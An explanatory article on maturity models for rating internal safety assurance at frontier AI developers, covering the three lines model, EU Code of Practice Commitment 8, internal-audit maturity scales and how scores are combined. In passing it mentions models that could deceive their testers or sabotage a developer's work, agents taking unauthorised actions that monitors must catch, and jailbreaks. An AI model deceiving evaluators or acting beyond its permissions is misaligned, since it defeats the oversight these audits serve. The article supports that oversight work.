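# Maturity models for rating internal safety assurance at frontier AI developers

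## What internal safety assurance is and what a maturity model measures

Assessors use a maturity model to grade how developed and dependable an organisation's practices are. The model is a set of ordered levels, usually numbered from 0 or 1 up to 5, each with written criteria. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and monitor what their AI agents do. Outsiders would like to see practices such as these graded. Internal safety assurance is the part of this work in which a developer checks itself, producing evidence-backed statements on whether its safety governance, risk management and controls work. A control is any measure a company takes to manage a risk, such as a software filter or a rule that two people must approve a release.

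### One claim on its way to the board

Suppose a developer lets AI agents write and run code on its own systems, and tells the public that "our monitoring catches unauthorised agent actions". The claim originates with the engineers who built the software that monitors the agents' logs, set its alarm threshold and respond to its alarms. They know what the monitor flagged but much less about what it missed, and every miss they find reflects badly on their own work.

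Risk staff oversee them by helping to decide which agents the monitor has to cover, asking for figures, and pushing back when the figures seem inadequate. Internal auditors then test the claim. They might plant unauthorised actions in a sample of agent sessions, count the alarms, check whether anybody acted on them, and look for agents whose logs never reach the monitor. They report the result to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

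Auditors call this arrangement the three lines model. The engineers are the first line, the risk staff the second and internal audit the third. The model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which issues the profession's global standards. The IIA's position paper on the model, current until this summer, described the lines as roles and allowed one team, or even one person, to hold both first- and second-line duties. Internal auditors, however, make no management decisions and do not give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. Risk staff can never be fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge feed into management's decisions. The IIA published a new version, written mainly for boards, in its *Statements of Position* on 8 July 2026. The new version keeps the three-line structure, according to *The IIA Updates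 Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary for the accounting firm CRI.

The board hires and dismisses the head of internal audit (the "chief audit executive"), approves the audit plan, and can meet the auditors without managers present, so it gets two reports on risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a division in which the chief risk officer reports how much risk there is, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report. In the example, the risk officer might report that the monitor caught forty unauthorised actions in a quarter, and the chief audit executive might report that the monitor did not cover a third of the agents.

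The IIA defines assurance as a statement that raises confidence in a process "when compared to established criteria". The claim still lacks such a criterion, because "catches" could mean catching nine actions in ten or all of them, within a minute or within a week. Someone has to define the term before an auditor can find the claim true or false, and if the engineers do so alone, they set the standard for judging their own work.

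### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a standing function that is organisationally independent of senior management, evaluates governance, risk management and controls across the company, and reports to the board. People often use the term more broadly, for any audit a company carries out on itself. Schuett's 2024 paper in *Risk Analysis* was among the first to argue that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function.

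Schuett argues that non-executive directors can lack information because they work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. This gap matters more at AI developers, where boards increasingly have a say in high-stakes safety decisions. His cautionary example is OpenAI in 2023, where directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett acknowledges that nobody can tell what, if anything, internal auditors would have changed.

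Auditors would also look for safety practices that do not work. Schuett lists four ways in which developers' tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead. The developer may never test for some capability. Results from the laboratory may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. And most tests record a model's behaviour without explaining it, so they would fail badly on a model able to deceive its testers. He has a similar worry about published safety frameworks, in which developers promise to pause if their safeguards fall short. A pause would be extremely costly, so those who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Auditors could sit in on the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the company follows its framework in substance or only in form. Finally, they could offer whistleblowers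 a confidential contact outside the management chain, though Schuett grants that internal audit does not typically do this.

Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks of audits, though he holds that they do not outweigh the benefits. Audits add friction and could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Much depends on the individuals involved, and few people know both auditing and AI. Methods for auditing a frontier developer did not exist when he wrote, and any that are developed may soon become outdated.

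That judgement rests on analogy. The studies he cites link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results, but they come from other industries, and internal audit has traditionally had a strong financial focus. He leaves empirical research on AI developers until one of them sets up an internal audit function. He also tells developers that the first to have internal auditors would get most of the public-relations benefit, yet in a footnote he repeats an old worry about external audit. The worry, which also applies to maturity grades, is that a company may gain more legitimacy from being seen to have an audit than from anything the audit finds.

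Schuett thought, based on public information, that no frontier developer had such a function. Later evidence is only a little more encouraging. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collects the accountability passages from twelve developers' safety policies. Only Microsoft's passage mentions internal audit, in one clause that places the policy under the company's general corporate procedures. At the other developers, managers do most of the checking. For example, Amazon's senior leadership reviews the safeguards, Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on safety to the chief scientist, and G42's governance board is made up of four of its own officers. Anthropic came closer to a third line in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, which promised regular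 internal reviews and a roughly annual review by an outside party.

A company may have internal auditors even if its safety policy doesn't mention them. Internal audit is standard in listed companies, so Amazon and Meta very probably have it. It is unclear whether those auditors ever examine AI safety, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of such assurance. Developers commission outside tests of particular capabilities and obtain security certificates, but assurance on company-wide governance, or on whether a developer keeps to its own safety framework, is largely absent.

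### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

European rules now give developers a reason to fill the gap. Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that providers may demonstrate compliance by other means. The overview gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission.

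The passage on assurance is Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories commit to defining who is responsible for "systemic risks", the code's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities, and they follow the three lines closely:

- **Oversight** of the company's risk processes, which belongs with a board committee or another independent body.
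- **Ownership** of the risks, which belongs with executives who run research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring**, under an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** about the adequacy of the risk processes, internal and "as appropriate" external, which goes to the board or another suitable independent body.

The measure does not require signatories to create an internal audit function. They allocate the four responsibilities across levels of the organisation that include internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit function, only "if available". The conditions under which a signatory can presume that it has fulfilled the measure are firmer about internal audit. They include assigning the assurance task to, for example, a chief audit executive or a relevant sub-committee, supported by "an internal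 audit function, or equivalent". For smaller companies, periodic assessment by the board is enough.

Gomez and colleagues read the commitment as leaving sourcing and structure to the company, and the wording supports that reading. The wording also defines quality loosely. The same condition includes the sentence "The Signatories' internal assurance activities are appropriate", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose. The ban on running research or product development covers the chief risk officer, but no matching sentence covers whoever provides the assurance. Measure 8.2 adds that boards and executives will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with a responsibility under 8.1, again in "appropriate" amounts. A regulator can check fairly easily that a signatory has named someone, but it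 needs a scale to judge the quality of that person's work, and a maturity model is one candidate.

### Maturity models

Maturity models grew out of total quality management, a family of management programmes built on continuous improvement. One of the best-known is the Capability Maturity Model, which Carnegie Mellon University developed to help organisations improve how they write software. Auditors also adopted the method, and The IIA's *Selecting, Using, and Creating Maturity Models* (2013) is a guide written for them. The levels run from 0, where a practice is missing or improvised, to 5, where it is sustained and optimised. The assessor scores separate components, such as staff skills or reporting lines, against a description of each level.

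The scale measures process. The guide defines the components as those "believed to lead to better outputs and better outcomes", a belief that may be based on a statistical study of many organisations or on a single meeting of experienced people. Results remain the ultimate test of a practice, but the model serves as a substitute when too many other things affect the results to judge the practice by them directly. There are few catastrophic AI failures to count, which makes the substitute especially appealing but also hard to check.

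Managers also accept a level more readily than a pass or a fail, and a level shows them the next step. In the guide's example, auditors rate a company's new charitable donations programme at level 3, call that adequate and recommend level 4. But the IIA warns that readers given only a level may not know what is good enough. For example, a board would not learn from "our monitoring is at level 3" whether the agents are safe to run.

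Level 5 is not always the right target either, because the last steps can cost more than they bring in. Under the guide, the target depends on management's tolerance for risk, though auditors should form their own view of which level is adequate. This approach works reasonably well for charitable donations, but less well where much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, who had no part in setting the tolerance. The IIA also cautions all users of these models that the ratings involve judgement and that a high rating can give management false confidence, since substantial risk may remain.

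### What the grade is a grade of

If the developer with the monitored agents announces a "level 4", the number could be a grade for the monitoring as a safety control, based on how many agents it covers, how quickly staff respond and whether anybody tests it. Such a grade goes out of date. Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an audit into the model's own behaviour, the systems around the model (including monitoring) and the governance above both. They judge that findings about models go out of date fastest, because ways of defeating safeguards keep evolving, and that findings about governance do so slowest.

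The rating could also describe the auditors' independence, competence and access to the board. The internal audit profession rates its own departments on scales of this kind. A company can score highly on such a scale and still have very poor monitoring. Its auditors may have just told the board that the monitor misses half of what it should catch. Weaker auditors would find fewer such problems to report.

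A rating could also describe the strength of the evidence. Auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance according to the nature, timing and extent of their tests, and the proposed AI Assurance Levels grade audits of AI developers similarly. If the evidence is thin, there is not yet much reason for confidence that the monitoring is good or bad. What the evidence covers also matters. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised an outside review that would cover procedural compliance and exclude substantive outcomes, so a clean result would have shown that the company took the steps it had promised, but not whether the safeguards worked.

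Readers can confuse one of these meanings with another when a company publishes a single number, and the confusion will usually make the company look better. For example, "Our assurance function is at level 4" sounds a lot like "our safeguards are at level 4".

### The auditee holds the evidence

In financial auditing, the organisation under assessment is called the auditee. In AI safety, the auditee is usually also the claimant, the party asserting that its safety practices are adequate. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI explains how its practices align with the EU code and with California's law on frontier AI. Outsiders can compare that text with the text of the code, but to find out whether the practices work they would need logs, test results and staff willing to talk, all of which are inside OpenAI.

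The three lines model helps only partly, because its purpose is to protect the board from relying on management alone. An auditor who does not answer to the chief executive gives directors a more independent view. To regulators and the public, however, the engineers, risk staff, auditors and board all belong to the organisation that made the claim, which also pays the auditors. Schuett accepts this limitation and wants external auditors as a complement, and eventually regulation, so that developers do not "grade their own homework".

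Using outside assessors also creates problems. Gomez and colleagues find that fully outsourced audit raises fewer doubts about independence than an in-house team does, but exposes more sensitive information. They lean towards a mixture, with a chief audit executive inside the company and specialists from outside. Even then, the developer would ordinarily choose the specialists, pay them and control what they see. The developer can easily share policies and organisation charts, but assessors need the logs, code and test results to check whether the monitor catches unauthorised actions, and sharing those poses the greatest security risk.

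## How a maturity scale for an audit function is built

Internal auditors have had maturity scales for rating their own departments since at least 2009. These scales already cover staff skills, access to information and independence from management, so they could be a starting point for rating the people who check an AI developer's safety practices. Much of the grade depends on choices that the designers of a scale make before the assessment begins.

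### Components, levels and criteria

The IIA's 2013 practice guide divides building a scale into three steps. The designer first decides the scale's purpose and picks its components, which the IIA considers the most important part. It recommends keeping to the "critical few" and leaving out most of what managers could do. For each candidate component, the designer asks whether managing it consistently would make the desired outcome more likely, whether leaving it out would make the outcome less likely, and what evidence connects the two.

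Competence and independence clearly belong on a maturity scale for auditors who test whether a developer's monitoring catches unauthorised agent actions. So does having their own budget, since a manager who controls the auditors' money can underfund an unwelcome audit. The case for including activity in professional associations is less clear, though the auditing profession's own scales include it.

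The designer then chooses the number of levels and names them. The IIA advises choosing the names carefully and says the catchphrase "best practice" causes confusion, because many processes do not need to be that good.

In the last step, the designer fills in a grid that describes what an assessor should expect to find for each component at each level. The IIA reprints such a grid from an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which uses it to rate its business processes on six components. One component covers the expectations of customers and other stakeholders. At level 1, staff identify or track those expectations informally. At level 5, stakeholders confirm that the process meets their expectations, and managers act to prevent mistakes. To reach any level, a process must also meet the requirements of every level below it.

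The IIA asks designers to check the grid in both directions. Along each row, a process that meets the description in a box should have a reasonable chance of achieving what the level's name implies. Down each column, level 3 for one component should be "appropriately equivalent" to level 3 for the next. The IIA offers no method for the second comparison, and it is hard to think of one. Nobody knows how much staff training is equivalent to a direct line to the board. This does little harm while the components' ratings stay separate, but it matters a great deal once someone adds them up.

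### The public-sector Internal Audit Capability Model

The IIA's Public Sector Committee called for a common scale in 2004 because internal auditing in government varied so much from country to country. The IIA's research foundation published one in 2009. The foundation took part of the structure from a Carnegie Mellon maturity model, according to Danescu's *The Public Sector Internal Audit Capability Model (IA-CM)*, a set of slides for people who assess their own departments. MacRae and Sloan have since revised the scale in *Internal Audit Capability Model (IA-CM) for the Public Sector* and added an online assessment tool.

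The model has six components:

- services and role of internal audit
- people management
- professional practices, such as planning and quality control
- performance management and accountability
- organisational relationships and culture
- governance structures

The five levels are Initial, Infrastructure, Integrated, Managed and Optimizing. Each box in the grid holds one or more "key process areas", which are clusters of related activities that serve one purpose. Of the 41 areas, ten are at level 2, fourteen at level 3, nine at level 4 and eight at level 5. Level 1 has none because it describes auditing that depends on the individuals doing it.

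The governance component comes closest to what outsiders would want to know about a developer's auditors. At level 2, the auditors have full access to the organisation's information, assets and people, and an established reporting relationship. Level 3 adds management oversight and a funding mechanism. At level 4, an independent body oversees the auditors for the first time, and their chief reports to the top-level authority. Level 5 is described only as independence, power and authority. A government audit department can therefore reach level 3 on governance with managers overseeing it.

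To reach a level, a department must master all of that level's key process areas and make them part of its normal routine, according to the PEFA Secretariat's *2022 Stocktaking of PFM Diagnostic Tools* (2023), a survey of instruments for assessing how governments manage public money. Mastery means carrying out the activities in an effective and lasting way. As in most maturity models, the department must also have completed all the lower levels. If the rule is taken literally, a department that had mastered 40 of the 41 areas, and lacked only full access to information, would be at level 1.

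Assessors may not apply the scale literally. Danescu asks them to consider whether they can skip levels, whether they can ignore a key process area, and whether all six components must be at the same level. The slides don't answer these questions, and an assessor who interpreted them generously could defend a much higher grade for the same department. The PEFA Secretariat adds that the method has no built-in quality assurance, so any check on the rating is up to the institution that carries out the assessment.

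### The Ambition Model

IIA Netherlands, the institute's Dutch branch, adapted the public-sector scale for organisations of all kinds and introduced its version, the Ambition Model, in 2016. *Overview and Application Guide* (Heesakkers, Stokkers and Vermeij, 2025) describes the current edition, which follows the Global Internal Audit Standards that took effect in January 2025. In 2020, the IIA's *From Conformance to Ambition* carried a note that the institute had not evaluated how the model related to its standards. But the IIA's 2024 manual for quality assessments lists the model as an optional tool, according to IIA Netherlands' *Ambition Model* page.

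The 2025 edition has five themes, thirteen subthemes and forty topics:

| Theme | Subthemes | Topics | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services and role of internal auditing | 2 | 7 | Cybersecurity audits, artificial intelligence |
| Professional development | 2 | 8 | Staff training, recruitment |
| Governing the internal audit function | 3 | 7 | Reporting line, funding |
| Strategic planning and performance measurement | 3 | 8 | Objectives, work with the external auditor |
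| Professional practices | 3 | 10 | Fieldwork, follow-up monitoring |

Under the topics, the designers listed the "essential activities" that a department must perform at each level. Users rate how far their department already performs each activity and how far they would like it to. Software plots the answers on a spider-web chart, with one line for the level achieved and another for the level desired.

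The guide's wording for the subtheme "Access and awareness" shows how the rungs differ. "CAE" stands for chief audit executive.

| Level | What the guide describes |
|---|---|
| 1 Initial | "No specific arrangements are made for data access" |
| 2 Infrastructure | "Full access to the organization's information, assets, and people", written into the audit charter |
| 3 Integrated | "The senior management supports the internal audit mandate" |
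| 4 Managed | "The CAE can attend key business meetings" on request |
| 5 Optimizing | "The CAE has a standing invitation" to top-level meetings and takes part in them |

Auditors have a full formal right to information from level 2. The higher levels measure their standing in the company, first by the support of senior managers and then by seats at meetings. A department at level 5 has no more right to see logs than one at level 2, although it would probably get them more easily. For an outsider who wants to know whether the auditors can see the evidence, the step from level 1 to 2 matters far more than the step from 4 to 5, even though the scale counts each as one level.

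### One practice, several levels

Designers also disagree about where a given practice belongs. A chief auditor who reports to the top-level authority is at level 4 in the public-sector model but level 3 in the Ambition Model. The differences are wider for "overall assurance", in which auditors judge governance, risk management and control across the whole organisation. This is at level 4 in the public-sector model, level 5 in the Ambition Model, and level 3 in Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Maturity Analysis Framework, template and example*, a grid that closely follows the public-sector one and carries a note that neither of its two creators has validated the content. An audit department could move two levels on this item by changing scales, so a claim to be "at level 4" means little unless the department names the scale.

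IIA Quality Services, the IIA's own assessment business, sells external reviews of audit departments and uses another scale. *Why Maturity Assessments Add Value to External Quality Assessments*, by two of its advisers, Kahl and Woller, describes its 2025 effectiveness framework. The framework has five levels: Not Effective, Partially Effective, Effective, Sustainable and Optimized. Each level depends on ratings of how well the department achieves the principles of the global standards, and Optimized requires full achievement of every principle.

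The lower levels are less clear. "Effective" and "Sustainable" have the same minimum rating, so the difference between them depends on descriptions such as heavier use of data analytics. Kahl and Woller also do not make clear whether a department receives one level overall or a level for each principle. If it receives one overall, a department that fails a single principle and fully achieves the rest fits no level, because its rating is too low for "Partially Effective" and "Not Effective" is only for departments that fail every principle.

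### Setting the target

The IIA wants users to set a target for each component before they assess anything. This order makes sense because managers who have already seen a score of 3 may choose 3 as their target.

Targets can differ within one company. In one of the IIA's examples, managers expect each of a hundred sales offices to reach level 5 eventually and let each office choose what to improve first. However, regional leaders must intervene immediately if an office scores 1 or 2 on any component. In another example, every process must reach level 3, and only those that managers consider critical go on to level 4 or 5.

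Cost is one reason to stop short of level 5, and the content of the upper levels is another. Level 5 of the Ambition Model includes audit leaders taking prominent roles in professional bodies, which may be good for the profession but gives a board little evidence of whether anyone tested the controls properly. Maureen Vermeij-de Vries, who began the model while she ran internal audit at the Dutch health insurer CZ, told the IIA that when she and her managers compared levels 3 and 5, the biggest changes involved moving people and resources away from compliance assurance and towards strategic auditing. A board that chiefly wants to know whether controls work could reasonably prefer a thorough level 3. Her colleague Els Heesakkers said they speak of "ambition" rather than "maturity" because a mature department may choose to stay at level 3, given its size, scope and goals.

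The IIA reprints an older six-level scale for rating a company's whole control environment, taken from COBIT 4.1, a framework for managing information technology. At level 3, controls are documented and periodically evaluated, but "some control weaknesses persist and impacts could still be severe". Even at level 4, managers are likely to detect most problems but not all. A company that sets level 3 as its target on this scale therefore accepts the possibility of severe failures, perhaps without realizing it.

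The design documents differ on who should choose the target level. The IIA leaves the choice largely to management. Danescu gives it to the organisation as a whole, which should consider its environment, its own nature and the state of its audit department. In the Ambition Model, the chief audit executive sets the target with input from parties such as the audit committee.

All these people have interests of their own. Managers may prefer a modest target for the auditors, who examine their work. A chief audit executive may like a target that the department already meets, or a high one that justifies more staff. Daco Daams, who led risk and audit at the staffing company Randstad, openly described this second use to the IIA. He said that executives shrug when he asks for money to comply with one more rule, but respond well when he presents the same request as an ambition.

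Within the company, the board has the best claim to set the target level, because it relies on the auditors' work and is neither the main subject of the audits nor the department asking for a budget. It should hear from both of those parties before it decides. The board also needs a minimum that it did not choose. The Ambition Model supplies one at level 3, where a department should roughly meet the global standards, although Heesakkers and colleagues warn that a department averaging 2.9 may conform to them and one averaging 3 may not. Where failures would mostly hurt people outside the company, there is a strong case for letting outsiders set the minimum and leaving the board free to aim higher.

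### From evidence to scores

The IIA's assessors use ordinary audit methods to place each component on the scale. They observe the work, question staff and repeat a control themselves to see whether they get the same result. Alternatively, managers can rate their own process and collect the evidence, and the auditors then check the rating.

The IIA then asks assessors to consider what the model has missed. Designers base scales on their experience of past processes, so new kinds of risk are missing from them. The Ambition Model, for example, had no topic for artificial intelligence until 2024. Before then, auditors at a company that depended heavily on AI could have earned excellent marks without examining it. The IIA therefore holds auditors responsible for finding significant risks whether or not the scale includes them.

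### Turning five scores into one

The sample chart in the IIA's guide shows a current level and a target for each component, and none of the guide's steps combines the components into a single number. Boards and outsiders still tend to ask for one grade, which can depend more on how the component scores are combined than on the scores themselves.

Suppose an assessor rates an audit department at 4 for staff competence, 4 for planning, 4 for fieldwork, 4 for reporting and 1 for independence, because its chief answers to the executive whose work the department audits. The five scores can produce almost any grade:

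| Method | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Median (the middle score) | 4 |
| Mean with equal weights | 3.4 |
| Mean with 40% of the weight on independence | 2.8 |
| Mean with two-thirds of the weight on independence | 2.0 |
| Lowest score | 1 |

If independence scores 1 and carries a share *w* of the weight, and the other four components each score 4, the weighted mean is 4(1 − *w*) + 1·*w*, or 4 − 3*w*. Doubling the weight of independence from an equal share of 20% to 40% gives a mean of 2.8, which still rounds to 3. The mean falls to 2 only when independence carries two-thirds of the weight, and it reaches 1, the result under the lowest-score rule, only when independence carries all of it.

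Equal weights are also a choice, which the designer can make without noticing. They make a subject count for more when it has more rows. If the designer splits competence into "qualifications" and "training", both rated 4, the mean rises from 3.4 to 3.5 although nothing in the department has changed.

The Ambition Model's software takes an equally weighted average, so high scores on other topics can hide a low one. The theme on governing the audit function has seven topics, including the reporting line. If a department scores 1 on its reporting line and 4 on the other six, its average for the theme is about 3.6. Across all forty topics, with every other score at 4, the average is 3.9. The 2018 edition of the *Internal Audit Ambition Model*, which the Dutch accountants' institute (NBA) helped to develop, partly addressed this with two "showstoppers". One of them kept a department from reaching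 level 3 on the relevant item unless its charter gave the chief audit executive a direct reporting line to the governing body. The block applied only to that item, and the other scores still went into the average. The 2025 guide describes only the average and doesn't mention showstoppers.

A more basic objection to averaging is that maturity levels form an ordinal scale, on which 4 is higher than 3 but nobody has established by how much. An average treats every step as equal. The department above has a mean of 3.4, which is higher than the 3.0 of a second department that scores 3 on all five components. But suppose most of the benefit comes from leaving the lowest level, so that the five levels are worth 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 points. The first department then averages 7.2 points and the second 8, which reverses their order. Both sets of values preserve the order of the levels, and the written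 criteria give an assessor no basis for choosing between them. The median avoids the problem because it relies only on order, but it gives the first department a 4 and completely hides its failing component.

Some people defend averaging the component scores. People who work with questionnaires have averaged ordered ratings for decades, and the results are often good enough when there are many items and no extreme scores. An average also reflects progress. Under the lowest-score rule, a department whose independence score stays at 1 gets the same grade even if it raises its other four components from 2 to 4. One harsh or mistaken rating can also determine the department's overall grade under that rule, which is a serious drawback when the ratings depend on judgement.

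How component scores are combined should depend on how the components work together. A strong training programme can make up for weak recruitment, so it is reasonable to average the two. But skilled fieldwork can't make up for a chief auditor whose boss can suppress the findings, because the fieldwork is only credible if the auditor is independent. The better design therefore uses a few components, such as independence and access, to cap the overall grade and averages the rest. Readers should also get the separate scores, so that they can spot a single weak component, such as the 1 in "4, 4, 4, 4, 1", and ask about it.

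### Reporting a level or a verdict

The IIA compares graded reports with the older pass-or-fail kind on clarity, managers' goodwill and, mainly, the type of objective the auditors are examining. A pass or fail suits legal compliance, because a company either meets a requirement or does not, and readers of a graded report may take anything below the top level as a sign of trouble. Levels suit complex or unfinished processes, where auditors would struggle to say exactly which shortcomings amount to a fail. Levels also reduce argument, because auditors who give a pass or fail can spend more time negotiating its wording than discussing what to improve.

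Auditors can give both a grade and a verdict by stating the current level, the target level and whether the gap is acceptable. This removes the main weakness of a graded report and obliges the auditor to commit to an opinion. A specific public promise, such as "our monitoring catches unauthorised agent actions", seems to require a verdict because it is either true or false.

The IIA gives the example of a manufacturing process that assessors rate as highly mature while customers keep rejecting its parts. The scale may still be valid, but a report that gives only the maturity level misleads its readers, so the auditors should decide how to report the actual results alongside it. They should also avoid language that guarantees an outcome, and disclose where the scale came from, who helped build it and why they consider it valid for the process being assessed. For auditors who did no analysis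 beyond applying the scale, the IIA provides wording to disclose this, including a warning that more analysis might have revealed other gaps.

According to the guide, auditors should also question a scale before they adopt it, since a poor one can lead managers to make changes that don't improve the outcome. Once the scale is in use, auditors should review it regularly. If a process with good scores fails, they should check whether a requirement in the grid was too low and, if so, raise it. The scale may also have stopped driving improvement if every process passes easily.

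Revising a scale keeps it useful but makes its grades harder to compare over time. The 2018 edition of the Ambition Model had six themes, eleven subthemes and 38 topics, which the current edition has rearranged. If a department scored 3.2 under the 2018 edition and 3.4 under the current one, it may have improved or just answered different questions. To find out, someone would have to rescore the old evidence under the current edition.

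## What the levels would mean at a frontier AI developer

No published scale appears to grade the internal assurance function of a frontier AI developer. The auditing profession's scales would fit loosely, but they do not specify which AI safeguards auditors should test or what evidence they would need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, but these grade an audit of the developer, and a company with no internal auditors could still commission such an audit.

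*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion, which concerns internal audit, is the nearest thing to a rating of the function. The score depends entirely on what a company promises in writing.

Anyone who wants a maturity model for internal safety assurance therefore has to build one, and Gomez and colleagues provide most of the material. They describe what a developer's auditors could examine, how often, with which staff and with what access, but they do not arrange these choices into levels.

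### What the auditors examine

Of the three layers that Gomez and colleagues distinguish, audits of the model get closest to the source of the risk. They check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do, and whether the filters that block harmful outputs withstand attack. But they require scarce specialists, can delay a release, and don't show whether somebody could steal the model.

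Audits of the surrounding systems cover access controls, incident response and monitoring, including of AI agents. Ordinary IT auditing methods work well for these audits. They can show whether staff would notice a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

Governance audits examine who makes safety decisions, who can overrule them and what information they have. They are the cheapest audits, since auditors mostly interview people and read documents, and the easiest to pass with good paperwork. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that Equifax had left unpatched. Because the company had risk registers and incident-handling policies, an assessor who looked only at governance might still have given it a respectable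 grade.

A high level for coverage should therefore require all three layers. It also needs an expiry date, because findings about models go out of date much faster than those about governance, with systems in between. Gomez and colleagues based this order on judgement and did not measure how long findings stay true.

### How often they audit

In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three releases would fall between annual audits. They consider annual audits suitable for governance and for stable systems, and want something faster for the rest.

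Quarterly audits take a lot of staff time. In Gomez and colleagues' sample audit plan, one audit of the company's tests for cyberattack capabilities takes 100 days of work. Repeating it every quarter would take 400 days a year, and the safety staff under audit would lose time as well. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for the period after a serious incident. A rapid review of a new problem takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Automated tests can run continuously on logs and access controls, but someone then has to audit the tests themselves.

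More frequent auditing is not always more mature. A developer that audits its board procedures every quarter and its output filters once a year has its priorities backwards, even if it does more audits than its competitors. Revising the audit plan takes much less work than repeating the audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend an annual plan with periodic updates as the minimum for a frontier developer.

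### Who does the work

Staffing arrangements do not fall into higher and lower levels either. In-house auditors work inside the company's security perimeter and get to know its systems, but those who come from the safety teams may audit controls they helped to design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. Outside firms look more independent, but they may also sell consultancy to the company they audit. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. The change made sense for a growing bank, but it would be odd to score either arrangement above the other.

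Outside involvement is also weaker evidence when reviewers do not check the underlying facts themselves. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. The review added an independent judgement of the argument, but many of the facts still came from Anthropic. A scale should therefore base most of the credit for outside involvement on what the outsiders were able to check.

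### What they need to see

Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors might need into four kinds:

| Kind | Examples | What auditors can judge with it | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board papers | How the company intends to govern safety | Low |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documents, test methods | Whether the design of a control is adequate | Moderate |
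| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff do what the procedures require | Medium to high |
| Technical | Logs, code, test results, model weights | Whether automated controls work | Highest |

These four kinds do come close to forming a ladder, because each supports a stronger conclusion than the one before. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but only operational audits revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them.

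Developers can limit the danger of technical access without refusing it. Gomez and colleagues suggest "clean rooms", where auditors can examine material but cannot copy it out, along with time limits, caps on the number of queries and a record of every session. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, limited access to the hidden reasoning of two of its models. If even restricted access is impossible, auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

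The most useful part of the paper for anyone building a scale is a list of thirteen kinds of evidence, each with a test that auditors could apply to it. Some examples:

- For the safety framework, auditors look for documented cases in which it stopped or materially changed a decision.
- For board minutes, they check whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns.
- For model weights, they verify cryptographically that the version the company tested is the version it released.
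- For reports from "red teams", who attack a model to find its weaknesses, they check that the fixes address the underlying causes as well as the particular prompts that worked.
- For incident reports, they confirm that each incident led to a suitable change in the model, the controls or the policy.

In each case, passing the test is harder than producing the document. The results still need interpretation. A safety framework that has never stopped anything may be ineffective, or the developer may never have built a model that came near its limits. Auditors would have to look at the developer's decisions to find out which.

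### Two maturity models for AI

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) is an early attempt to bring maturity models to this field. It builds on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It was written because organisations seldom put AI ethics into practice and a maturity model could help them do so. It covers AI risk management in general, which is much broader than the work of checking that management.

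A newer model offers more to borrow. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, deal with AI that controls physical machines, such as robots and self-driving cars. They start from ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and break it into 159 questions. For each question the assessor first decides whether the company meets the requirement. The assessor then scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

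- **Traceability**: records link responsibilities, decisions and changes to the requirement.
- **Operationalization**: staff carry out the practice consistently.
- **Monitoring**: somebody gathers evidence that it works.
- **Improvement**: problems lead to changes.
- **Cross-layer integration**: the relevant technical and management teams coordinate.

Seventeen rules turn the five scores into one of five levels, from Initial to Optimized. To reach the fourth level, Managed, a practice needs sufficient scores for monitoring and improvement, however good its paperwork. An unresolved breach of the standard also limits the level a practice can reach. The software reports the "binding constraint", the score or rule that keeps the practice from the next level.

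The method sets a higher target level for practices that could cause serious physical harm or that are critical to safety or security. Surve and colleagues tried it on the 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. They rated the control of the car's behaviour after a collision as Initial, against a target of Managed. Improvement was the factor that limited the rating.

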